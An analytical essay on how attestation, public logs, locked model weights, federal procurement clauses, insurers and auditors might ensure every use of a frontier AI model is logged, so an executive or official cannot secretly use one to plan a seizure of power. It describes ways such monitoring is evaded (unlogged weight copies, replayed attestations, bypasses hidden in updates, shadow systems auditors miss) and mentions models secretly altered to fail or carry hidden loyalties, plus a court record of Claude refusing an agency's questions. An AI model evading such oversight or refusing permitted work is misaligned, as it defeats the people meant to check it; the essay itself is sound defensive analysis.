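Most people who use a frontier model reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The client, the program that sends the requests, could refuse to send a query until the provider's server proves that it will log the query. iPhones already run a similar check on Apple's AI servers, but to make sure that those servers don't keep users' data.

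### Checking a server before sending a query

Suppose a hospital wants to send a query about a patient to an AI model, but only if the server logs it. The hospital's client could check this through remote attestation. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes most of the necessary steps for a service that summarises private messages.

1. The client asks the server for an attestation and sends a random number with the request.
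2. The server's trusted execution environment (TEE) creates a new public key and a matching private key. The processor then signs a report that covers the random number, the public key and the measurement, a fingerprint of the loaded software.
3. The client checks that the signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer, whose root key it already holds.
4. The client checks that a public log has recorded this measurement, and that the software version hasn't expired or been withdrawn.
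5. The client confirms which log the server writes its queries to, by checking that the measured software contains the public key of a log that the hospital trusts.
6. If everything matches, the client encrypts the query so that only that TEE can read it, and sends it.

WhatsApp performs all these steps except the fifth, because Meta's service keeps no log of queries. CORDE does let its users make that check.

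The random number prevents a server from reusing an old attestation. Meta's system originally lacked this protection, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). An attacker who had broken into a TEE once could have kept replaying its attestation from a fake server, and users' phones would have sent their messages to that server. Meta fixed this before launch.

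Even a fresh attestation shows only which software is running. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can't guarantee that the software has no vulnerabilities or backdoors. It can also miss settings loaded after the processor has measured the software. Meta's servers loaded some settings this way, so an insider at Meta could have used them to run malicious code while the attestation stayed valid. In a service that promised to log queries, a similar flaw could let an insider switch off the log without any client noticing.

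Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The fixes are reassuring about Meta's service, but the findings suggest that a client shouldn't rely on attestation until outside experts have examined the whole system.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the closest thing in use to a browser's refusal of unlogged certificates. When a request is too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac, the device can send it to Private Cloud Compute servers, which run larger models. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts the request only for servers whose attested software matches a release in a public, append-only log.

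If the device finds inconsistencies in the log, it doesn't send the request, and the user may get an alert in the Settings app. Apple's support page describes no way to send the request anyway, whereas Chrome users could often click through its warnings. Apple can probably accept blocking requests because features that run on the device, which handle simpler tasks, continue to work.

The log gives outsiders a record of every release that devices will accept. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so a release could handle requests for up to three months before outside researchers could inspect it. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reported that Apple launched a virtual research lab to help researchers with these inspections.

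Google doesn't own most of the websites whose certificates Chrome checks, but Apple makes the phone, writes the servers' software and approves every release. Apple's check is therefore strong against an intruder or a rogue technician, who would have to get malicious software into the public log before any phone would use it. It is weaker against Apple's leadership, which could approve a malicious release and hope nobody noticed.

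In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, so one company now owns some of the machines and another approves their software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, at least two independent vendors must vouch for the software. Apple said it would phase in the full protections that summer.

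Somebody also has to check the hardware that produces the attestations. At Apple, several teams inspect each server and an outside observer monitors them. The accounting firm Ernst & Young has separately examined Apple's claims about its controls over server preparation, according to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026).

### Google and Meta's versions

Meta relies on an outside company, Cloudflare, for its log. WhatsApp contains Cloudflare's public key and rejects any server that can't show Cloudflare's signature for its software. The log includes fingerprints of Meta's programs and AI models, but outsiders can inspect only the programs. The log is a simple list without the Merkle tree of a transparency log. Trail of Bits noted that the arrangement depends on a central party being honest.

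Google's Private AI Compute, which handles requests from its Pixel phones, leaves more of the checking to Google. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group spent 100 working days reviewing the system for Google and describe it in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025). The phone encrypts data with a public key that Google has built into its software. An internal Google service holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that have a token. Another internal system issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

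Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well from a rogue administrator, because no single employee can compromise the central systems. Google could still let user data escape if it decided to do so "as a whole organization". They think some such power is unavoidable, because a model has to work on unencrypted data and Google makes the chips. A chief executive who wanted to use that power would have to persuade several teams to help, rather than just one engineer.

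Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (November 2025) said Google published fingerprints of its servers' software and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations in future releases. Smaller companies already let customers check the server software for themselves. Tinfoil, which hosts AI models in TEEs, has the client check a signature from Intel or AMD and compare the software with a public log run by Sigstore, a signing service some package registries use.

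| Service | Who checks the server's software | Where its fingerprint appears | What happens to queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Public append-only log | Deleted after the reply |
| Meta's Private Processing | The user's phone | Log run by Cloudflare | Not kept after the session |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Mainly Google's internal systems | Ledger published by Google | Discarded after the session |

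All three services log their software but avoid logging queries. Apple requires that its servers keep no personal data after a reply, "including via logging", and left out the general-purpose logging tools that data centres normally use. The services also pass requests through outside relays that hide the user's internet address. A minister who used one of these services to plan a coup would therefore leave no record of his queries, and the provider would have trouble identifying him.

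### Adding a log of queries

The same check could also show that a server keeps a log, because attestation works for any software. The provider's software would have to wait for a receipt from the log before releasing each reply, as CORDE does before releasing data. The measurement would have to include the log's public key.

The log would need to be outside the provider's control, and the client should get a receipt for the log entry with the reply. The client could then check that the receipt matches its query and, later, that the entry is still in the log.

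A log of AI use has to record who made each request. This is harder to reconcile with the existing services, which give users anonymous tokens so that an attacker can't single out one person's requests. The server could encrypt the name and the query so that only an investigator could read them, but users would then have to trust whoever held the investigator's key.

Researchers have built some of the pieces, though mostly to answer other questions about a provider's honesty.

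### Attestable Audits

A company might have a safe model audited and then serve customers a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a way for customers to detect this without the company revealing its model.

The model's developer and an auditor each check a TEE's attestation, then send it encrypted files. The developer sends the model, and the auditor sends the test questions and the program that runs them. Neither can see the other's files, so the developer can't train the model to pass the test. The TEE runs the test and publishes the result in a transparency log, with fingerprints of the model and the test.

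When a customer later sends a prompt, another TEE confirms that it has loaded the audited model. The TEE returns the reply with a signed statement linking the model, prompt, reply and audit result. The customer could show this statement to a regulator if the model did something the audit should have caught.

This statement contains much of what a log entry needs, but only the customer receives it. The TEE stores nothing after the session, and the public log contains no prompts. A plotter could delete his copy. The TEE could send a fingerprint of every statement to the log before releasing the reply, which seems a fairly small addition to the design.

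The prototype was expensive because it ran on a TEE without an AI chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same processors without the TEE's protection and $0.12 on an AI chip running a more precise version of the model. The AI chip was also about 100 times faster. Schnabl and colleagues expect that AI chips with built-in TEE support could cut the extra cost to about five times. That estimate may be pessimistic, since *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a slowdown of only about 20% for TEEs on Nvidia's H100 chip.

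The design depends on the honesty of the TEE's manufacturer, which was Amazon for the prototype. Running the audit on several manufacturers' TEEs would let people choose which manufacturer to trust. But each TEE would hold the developer's model, so a flaw in any of them could leak it.

### IMMACULATE

Guo and colleagues worry instead that a provider might charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one. They suggest that an auditor pose as an ordinary customer and check a random sample of replies.

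The provider first publishes a fingerprint of its model, which prevents it from later claiming to have offered a different one. The model calculates scores for the possible choices of each token, and the server saves these scores and sends the customer a fingerprint of them with the reply. After receiving a reply, the auditor reveals who it is and demands a proof. The server must rerun the published model at full precision and prove how far the new scores differ from the saved ones. Small differences are normal, but a cheaper model produces many more large ones.

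In tests on open models, the method caught at least 42% of replies from a smaller substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of replies from the right model run with less precise arithmetic. The researchers had too few replies to measure the false alarm rate directly, so they extrapolated with a statistical model and estimated it at below one in 100,000.

Catching only 1% of dishonest replies can be enough if the provider cheats often. Suppose it cheats on 10% of queries. Each audit then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% chance of exposing it, and 3,000 audits have a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of doing so at least once. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original reply, but 3,000 proofs would add little to the computing load of a provider that answers billions of queries a day. Saving the scores slowed the servers by no more than 1%.

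IMMACULATE is meant to avoid expensive AI chips with TEEs, but its prototype still produces its proofs inside an Intel TEE. Its users would therefore have to trust Intel, although Guo and colleagues describe IMMACULATE as working without trusted hardware. Proofs that rely only on mathematics exist, but are much slower.

An auditor could test a log the same way, by sending ordinary-looking queries and then searching the log for them. If the provider left out 10% of entries at random, an auditor who sent 29 queries would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since 0.9²⁹ is about 5%.

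But the auditor can look only for its own queries, so however many it sends, it won't discover that the executive's memo is missing from the log. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider can't tell the auditor from its other customers, but a provider can easily recognise its own chief executive. They also assume that the provider cheats on at least 10% of queries to save money, while the executive needs only one unlogged reply and doesn't mind what it costs.

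### When the insider is the client

A client that refuses to use an unlogged server can only keep its own queries from going unlogged. Even if a million customers insist on logging, the executive who wants to avoid it can use a client that doesn't check.

Other clients' demands could still restrict some insiders. If large customers insisted on attested logging, a provider might run the logging software on every server in its public service rather than maintain two versions. The service would then log a minister's queries even if his own client didn't check for logging. To avoid this, he would have to use another provider or get someone at this one to set up a private server for him.

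The provider's executive can get such a server much more easily. His engineer could copy the model's weights onto a machine that no customer contacts, and the public servers would still pass every check.

Attestation would restrict him only if the weights couldn't run anywhere else.

### Locking the weights to attested machines

A developer could encrypt the weights and release the key only to TEEs that run approved logging software, much as the flexHEG designers propose for their tamper-proof chips. When a server started, a key service would check its attestation, as the hospital's client did, and then encrypt the key so that only that server's TEE could decrypt it.

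Parts of this are already available. In Attestable Audits, the developer releases its model only to a TEE whose measurement it has checked, and Intel's documentation for its attestation service includes a demonstration of releasing keys for AI models. Both are meant to protect the developer from outsiders, so the developer can keep an unencrypted copy of the model. To restrict the executive, the weights would have to be encrypted from the start of training.

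This is difficult for frontier models because they need many chips working together. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues said the H100's TEE couldn't span several chips. Meta does use several H100-generation chips for some requests, but the links between them are unencrypted. Meta says Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips support encrypted links.

If the developer held the key, the executive could order its release to any machine he liked. A single outside holder would be better, but the executive might bribe or threaten them. The developer could instead split the key into five shares, any three of which could unlock the weights. It would keep one share and give one to each of four outside organisations. Each holder would check the server's attestation and send its share directly to the TEE, so nobody would see the whole key.

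The executive would then have to win over two of the four outsiders. If each had an independent 10% chance of giving in, he would succeed about 5% of the time, compared with 10% if there were only one outside holder. This advantage would shrink if the same threat worked on all four, for example because they were all in one country whose government supported him. If too few people held shares, losing three shares would also make the model permanently unusable.

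The holders would have to approve software as well as machines. Meta releases a new version of its servers' basic software about once a week, with the latest security fixes. If an AI company did the same, the holders would have to review every update quickly, or the executive could hide a way around the log in an update. They would also need to confirm that the servers were running the software they had reviewed. Trail of Bits classed it as a serious problem that Meta did not let outsiders confirm this, and said that Meta had made progress but still found it difficult to make this possible.

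The executive could also attack a machine physically, and Trail of Bits warns that AMD's TEEs don't fully protect against advanced physical attacks. Attestation doesn't normally reveal whose building a machine is in, although Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, describes a public registry where anyone can check whether a machine belongs to Google. Holders could refuse to release the key to machines outside approved data centres, but the executive might own those too. In a private messaging service, an attack on one TEE exposes the messages that pass through it, but here it could expose the key to the weights, which would let him run the model without a log from then on.

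Locked weights would therefore make unlogged use much harder without ruling it out. The executive would need several outside accomplices or a difficult attack on the hardware, instead of one cooperative engineer. No frontier developer appears to have given outsiders this kind of control over its models.

### Would clients want to be logged?

Many clients don't want their queries logged, as Anthropic's customers made clear in the summer of 2026. The trade publication PPC Land reports that WhatsApp now has an Incognito Chat for private conversations with AI, which uses Meta's Private Processing. Someone who chose it for privacy would have little reason to demand a log.

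Customers might object less to a log that contained only fingerprints. The hospital could keep the patient's details itself, and the log would show only that the hospital had sent some query to a particular model at a particular time. The hospital could later prove what it had asked and what the model had answered. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that has to prove in court after an accident that an audited model was driving. Such customers benefit from a record, but they might prefer to keep it themselves and produce it only when it helps them.

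Companies that write client software could require logging by default even if customers don't ask for it, as browser makers did with Certificate Transparency. But AI developers often write the software that customers use to reach their models. In that case, the developer would be adding a check on its own servers, and the executive could tell his staff to leave it out.

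## Can buyers and insurers insist on logged use?

An AI company's chief executive can tell staff to leave a logging check out of the company's own software, but customers and insurers can make logging a condition of dealing with the company. A large buyer could refuse to sign a contract unless the company logged every use of its models, including use by its own employees. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that keeps no logs, or to pay a claim when the records are missing.

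Buyers and insurers accept or refuse a company as a whole, whereas Chrome refuses individual certificates. Suppose a bank makes logging of internal use a condition of a three-year contract. If the executive gets his memo from an unlogged copy of the model, the contract continues, because the bank cannot see queries inside the company. The bank can cancel only if somebody finds the copy and reports it. The threat of cancellation therefore works much like a fine, which may persuade a company to keep logs but would do little to deter an executive who hopes to control a country.

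### What federal contracts require

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that many American federal agencies use. On 19 October 2026 it put into effect a clause for buying large language models, which generate text. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies when such a model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of it.

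If the model reasons in steps, retrieves documents or acts as an agent, the supplier must give the agency a summary of the steps the system records. The summary must appear in an audit trail that the agency's own software can read. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that contractors also need audit logging systems. An agency could use these records to find out what an employee's AI agent did last month, if the system recorded it.

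The drafts show that the clause is mainly meant to protect the government from its suppliers. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, counted logs as government data. The supplier could use that data only to perform the contract and had to delete it at the end. The supplier also had to log every time its staff looked at government data, and let the government see those entries. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a June version under which audit logs had to track processing without capturing the data itself. An investigator with such a log could see that an official had used the model, but not what the official had asked.

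Under the final clause, logs and metadata are no longer "Data Outputs", one of the two kinds of government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The official's prompts are the other kind, "Data Inputs", so a supplier that logged them would presumably still have to protect them and delete them when the contract ended. The audit trail goes to the agency that bought the system, so if the plotter runs that agency, his own staff hold the evidence.

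The clause doesn't help with the executive's copy either, because it excludes systems that contractors use internally and that the government doesn't buy or access. GSA could in principle write a broader clause and has a strong way to enforce one. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes a provision that lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time".

GSA also moved quickly. It circulated its first draft in January 2026 and had binding terms by October. By contrast, the logging duties in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, won't apply until December 2027. But GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, so it can withdraw the clause just as quickly.

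### A promise signed by the chief executive

An earlier condition on federal purchases lasted less than two years after it took full effect. In 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to get software producers to promise that they followed secure development practices. The cybersecurity agency CISA published a standard form in 2024, and agencies needed a signed copy before they could use certain software. Producers stated, among other things, that they protected their development systems with multi-factor authentication and regularly logged and audited access to them. The producer's chief executive, or an employee he had authorised, signed the form.

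There seems to be no public count of how many producers complied, and no good evidence that their software became safer. OMB director Vought (2026) withdrew the requirement in January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it ignored insecure hardware (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

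Each agency now decides for itself whether to keep using the form. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster predicts that this will create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the process into the main federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

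A four-paragraph memo ended the requirement, so a government can evidently change what it requires in its next contract. Forethought argued that terms of purchase are a durable safeguard because a government can't rewrite them unilaterally, but that applies at most to contracts already signed.

A signed promise is also weak evidence that all use is logged. A chief executive who had ordered an unlogged copy of a model would be vouching for his own conduct. An honest deputy who signed in his place could vouch only for the servers he knew about. GSA's new clause relies partly on such promises. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors can show that they have vetted their subcontractors by collecting attestations from them or by using existing audits.

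### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A powerful buyer may also use its position to remove a supplier's conditions. Scientific American reports that Anthropic made Claude available on a platform for secret government work in late 2024, and that by public accounts it was the first large language model to run inside classified systems. The Pentagon later demanded that AI be available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions because of concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. It said publicly that it would prefer to keep serving the Pentagon with both restrictions in place, but would help it move to another supplier if necessary.

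In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, relied on two laws to bar Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain. In August a federal judge in California found the ban unlawful under the first law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the second by two votes to one, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

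The appeals court only had to decide whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the second law doesn't require a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought the law did require one.

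Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because that court had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

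The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with Claude, not logging. But a supplier that refused to serve the military without an outside log would also be setting a condition on military operations, and the same law might let the Pentagon exclude it. For civilian suppliers, GSA's March and June drafts would have prohibited AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". A supplier's own rule against unlogged use could well have counted as one.

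The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, only half a percent of the $40 billion annual turnover of the company in the earlier example. But the ban also prevents other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so the Pentagon can affect far more business than its own.

A developer may not be able to monitor such a customer anyway. Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If a general on a classified network asked Claude to help plan a coup, any log would belong to the military.

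The Pentagon has its own reason to want logs from developers. The court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would fail during legitimate operations. A record of everyone who used or changed the model inside the company would help detect such tampering, and could also expose an executive who had a secret loyalty built into the model. So a government buyer could reasonably insist on logs of the developer's internal use while resisting any outside record of its own use.

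### AI exclusions and AI policies

Some insurers have responded to AI by refusing to cover it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from American regulators to offer policies that excluded AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, produced optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions don't encourage logging, because a company loses its cover even if it keeps perfect records.

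Exclusions create demand for separate AI policies, and the sellers of those policies can set conditions. In 2025 Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected, and it assesses each system before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched the same year, combines insurance with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard requires logging of a model's activity, which comes close to making logs a condition of cover. The logs are meant to help investigate faults in an AI product, and the insured company would normally keep them itself.

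### How insurers spread multi-factor authentication

Insurers have changed companies' security practices before. After heavy losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, cyber insurers began asking applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication (MFA). MFA requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Many applicants without MFA had to pay more or couldn't get cover.

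In a 2022 survey by the security company Sophos, 97% of organisations with cyber insurance said they had changed their defences to improve their insurance position. The survey relied on reports from IT staff, and Sophos sells the kind of products they might have bought. Ransomware also gave companies a good reason to adopt multi-factor authentication (MFA) without pressure from insurers. Still, insurers' demands probably had some effect, since companies had to answer the question about MFA every time they renewed.

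Insurers have also withheld money over false or incomplete answers. In 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The company had said it used MFA to protect its servers, but Travelers found that MFA protected only the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. In 2025 the Canadian city of Hamilton disclosed that its insurer had rejected its claim for a ransomware attack because the city hadn't fully introduced MFA. By then the attack had cost the city about C$18 million.

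In both cases the insurer discovered the gap only after the attack, when it had a reason to investigate. The problem in both was partial coverage, as it would be with a log that omits one server. But MFA is easier to check than a log's completeness, because an inspector can try to log in to the systems he can find. Managers also usually want MFA to work because it protects the company from criminals, whereas a complete log would restrain the managers themselves.

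An insurer's interest in logs depends on what it expects to pay. Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance each year of an ordinary claim for $20 million, such as one from a customer whose files an agent deleted. The expected cost to the insurer is $400,000. If good logs cut that by a quarter, by helping engineers fix faults early, they are worth $100,000 a year to the insurer, which might well insist on them. (Logs can also raise the cost of a claim, if they show that the company knew about a fault and did nothing.)

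Now suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that an executive uses the model to seize power, and that the policy pays at most $50 million. The insurer's expected loss is only $5,000 a year, however much harm the coup does. It may owe nothing, because standard war exclusions extend to insurrection and "usurped power", and liability policies generally don't cover deliberate crimes by the people in charge. The insurer therefore has almost no financial reason to look for the executive's server.

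### What an auditor could confirm

Banks and insurers aren't equipped to search an AI company's data centres, so they would have to rely on an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would indicate how far outsiders can trust an audit's conclusions. Two of the paper's many contributors work at AIUC, which would benefit from a larger market for audits.

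| Level | Length and rough cost | Access to logs and computing records | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Little beyond tests of one system and selected internal documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs and records of how the company divides its computing power | "Shadow" systems and sophisticated fraud |
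| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs and compute accounting, with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Deception that compromises the monitoring, or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, attested hardware and unannounced inspections | New methods of evasion and compromised hardware |

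Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures loose estimates. They consider AAL-1 achievable now and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027.

Today's buyers can therefore demand only the levels that are likely to miss the executive's private copy. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's word for most things. At AAL-2, he sees samples of the logs and assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving him. The executive's copy is an extreme case of what Brundage and colleagues warn of as "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known system and misses a riskier one elsewhere, such as an internal research model.

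AAL-3 would give the auditor continuous access and the right to examine anything. But Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-3 conclusion is that compute accounting rules out undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold, and writing a memo would use far less computing power. AAL-4 is meant to detect shadow systems when the company is trying to hide them. Its methods include rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted computing power, which might persuade the engineer who set up the server to come forward.

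A buyer could use two other parts of the proposal even at the lower levels. The first is that an auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. The contract could treat such a refusal as a breach, so the buyer wouldn't have to prove that anything was missing from the logs. The second is that a certificate should lapse automatically when a material change invalidates it. Buyers who used a model only while its developer held a current certificate would be acting a little like browsers, though the certificate would still describe the company and not the query.

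Large buyers can more easily afford an audit. An AAL-2 audit for $1 million adds 0.5% to the cost of a $200 million contract but 20% to that of a $5 million one. Smaller buyers could share one audit, as shoppers do when they look for the safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test their products. But buyers that compete with each other would all have to insist on the same terms, or the developer could sell to those that didn't. Anthropic's customers did cooperate recently, but to get less data retention, and most of them would gain little directly from a log of Anthropic employees' queries.

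Sharing an auditor would also help keep the auditor independent. Brundage and colleagues cite the frauds at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. If a group of banks and insurers chose and paid the auditor, the executive couldn't dismiss the auditor without losing their business. That would constrain a company that needed their money. It would constrain an official much less, because the official's department is the customer and governments generally don't buy insurance for their own operations.

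## What power does an enforcer gain, and who checks it?

Buyers, insurers and auditors can put pressure on an AI company's executive, but only someone much more powerful could stop him from using a model without logging it. A chipmaker, cloud host or government with that power could also block logged use that it disliked, or let its friends use models without logging. Someone with authority over the enforcer could order it to do either.

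The earlier calculation applies to any demand, not just logging, so it suggests how large this power could be. If a model is worth 100 to an honest company and enforcers control 90% of the supply, the company will accept any condition that costs it less than 90. Logging might cost it only 1, so enforcers could demand much more, such as a promise not to work for a rival.

Browser makers have had this kind of power over certificate authorities for years.

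### Symantec and Entrust

In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to questionable certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), an investigation found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known about security deficiencies there for some time. After months of public debate, Google announced that Chrome would reject the older Symantec certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from that October. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding it.

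Silicon UK's *Google And Symantec Clash Over Certificate ‘Failures’* reports that Symantec called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading". Google said the problem affected 30,000 certificates, but Symantec admitted to 127 and said they had harmed no consumers. The companies seem to have counted different things, since Google included certificates from partners whose work nobody had properly supervised. Symantec also said that every major certificate authority had issued faulty certificates, and complained that Google had singled it out.

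Softpedia's *Google intends to deprecate Symantec CA-issued certificates* quotes a broader objection from Symantec's Roxane Divol. She expected Google to impose shorter certificate lifetimes on the whole industry, although the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, had voted against the idea. Her concern was justified, but Apple was the company that acted, limiting new certificates to 398 days in 2020 after the forum had rejected a similar limit. The authorities had to comply because they couldn't risk losing Apple's users.

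Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from another large authority, Entrust. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust conceded much of this. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) admitted that the company had misread the industry's rules and had then given customers more than the permitted five days to replace faulty certificates. But he described some of the errors as unrelated to security.

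So neither authority was innocent, and Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* attributes the decision on Symantec to a consensus among browser makers. It is harder to say whether the punishment was proportionate. Under its policy, Google weighs an authority's value to Chrome users against the risk of keeping it. This test is sensible but vague, and Google decides the result. Google also issues certificates, so it was judging competitors.

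Certificate Transparency made it easier for Google to remove Entrust. An authority can put a false date on a certificate, but the logs separately date their receipts, called SCTs. Chrome could therefore reject Entrust certificates with SCTs dated after 11 November 2024 and keep accepting existing ones until they expired, so thousands of websites didn't have to replace their certificates at once. A system built to expose bad certificates thus let Google shut out an authority with less disruption, and an enforcer may use a power more often when it is less disruptive.

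### One log from Google

Until 2022, Chrome required at least one SCT from a log run by Google. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) explains that the rule was meant to keep the system stable while nobody knew how well logging would work across the whole web. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) discusses the danger that log operators might conspire to hide a certificate. Under the rule, they would have needed Google's help.

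In 2018, a website owner anywhere in the world could get a normal certificate only if Google's servers were working. For 61 minutes on 30 November, those servers blocked many of the requests they received. Belvin (2018), in *Temporary outage of Google CT Logs*, explains that Google had combined the traffic of several logs without raising the limit above which its software treats traffic as an attack. Google's own programs for copying certificates into the logs then pushed traffic over the limit, and the software rejected 85% of all requests. Let's Encrypt's *2018.11.30 Production Google CT Log Submission Failures* (2018) estimates that 40,000 requests for certificates failed. Let's Encrypt had been using two Google logs, but both blocked it.

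Google's official figures showed no breach of its 99% uptime target. Its monitoring program sent requests at a steady rate, so the software never classified it as an attacker, and the program recorded the logs as available throughout. This was unintentional, but a log operator could deliberately shut out one customer in the same way and still publish excellent uptime figures. A monitor would have to pose as an ordinary customer to detect it.

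Chrome dropped the requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022, and now requires SCTs from at least two different operators. By then some copies of Chrome were reporting SCTs they had encountered, so Google could check whether the logs had published the certificates. This kind of audit would be less likely to catch an AI executive, because the false receipt for his memo would go only to his own server, whereas a fraudulent certificate has to reach strangers' browsers, any of which might report it.

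Google still decides who counts as a separate operator. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* specifies operators "as recognized by Chrome".

### The dispute over Article 45

The European Union tried to limit browser makers' power by law. Its 2014 regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS, created a type of certificate that identifies the person or company behind a website. Only providers supervised by a national government can issue these qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs). Browser makers mostly ignored them, and few websites used them. In 2021 the European Commission proposed amending Article 45 of the regulation to require browsers to recognise QWACs and display the owner's identity.

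Supporters argued that browser makers had become regulators without any oversight of their own. A certificate authority that Chrome rejected had nowhere to appeal, and it might be competing with Google for customers. By contrast, QWAC providers had to pass regular independent audits, and the governments that supervised them answered to voters. Supporters also thought people would be harder to defraud if they could see who owned a website.

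Opponents feared that governments would abuse certificates that browsers weren't allowed to reject. A government that controlled a trusted certificate authority could impersonate a bank or newspaper and read the traffic. Last Chance for eIDAS's *Last Chance to fix eIDAS* (2023) warned that the law would "radically expand" governments' ability to spy on their citizens. By 8 November 2023, 504 scientists and researchers from 39 countries had signed an open letter against the draft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023). The letter said that one country's mistake or misconduct would affect people in all the others. Browser makers had already caught several governments' certificate authorities issuing fraudulent certificates, including one in an EU country.

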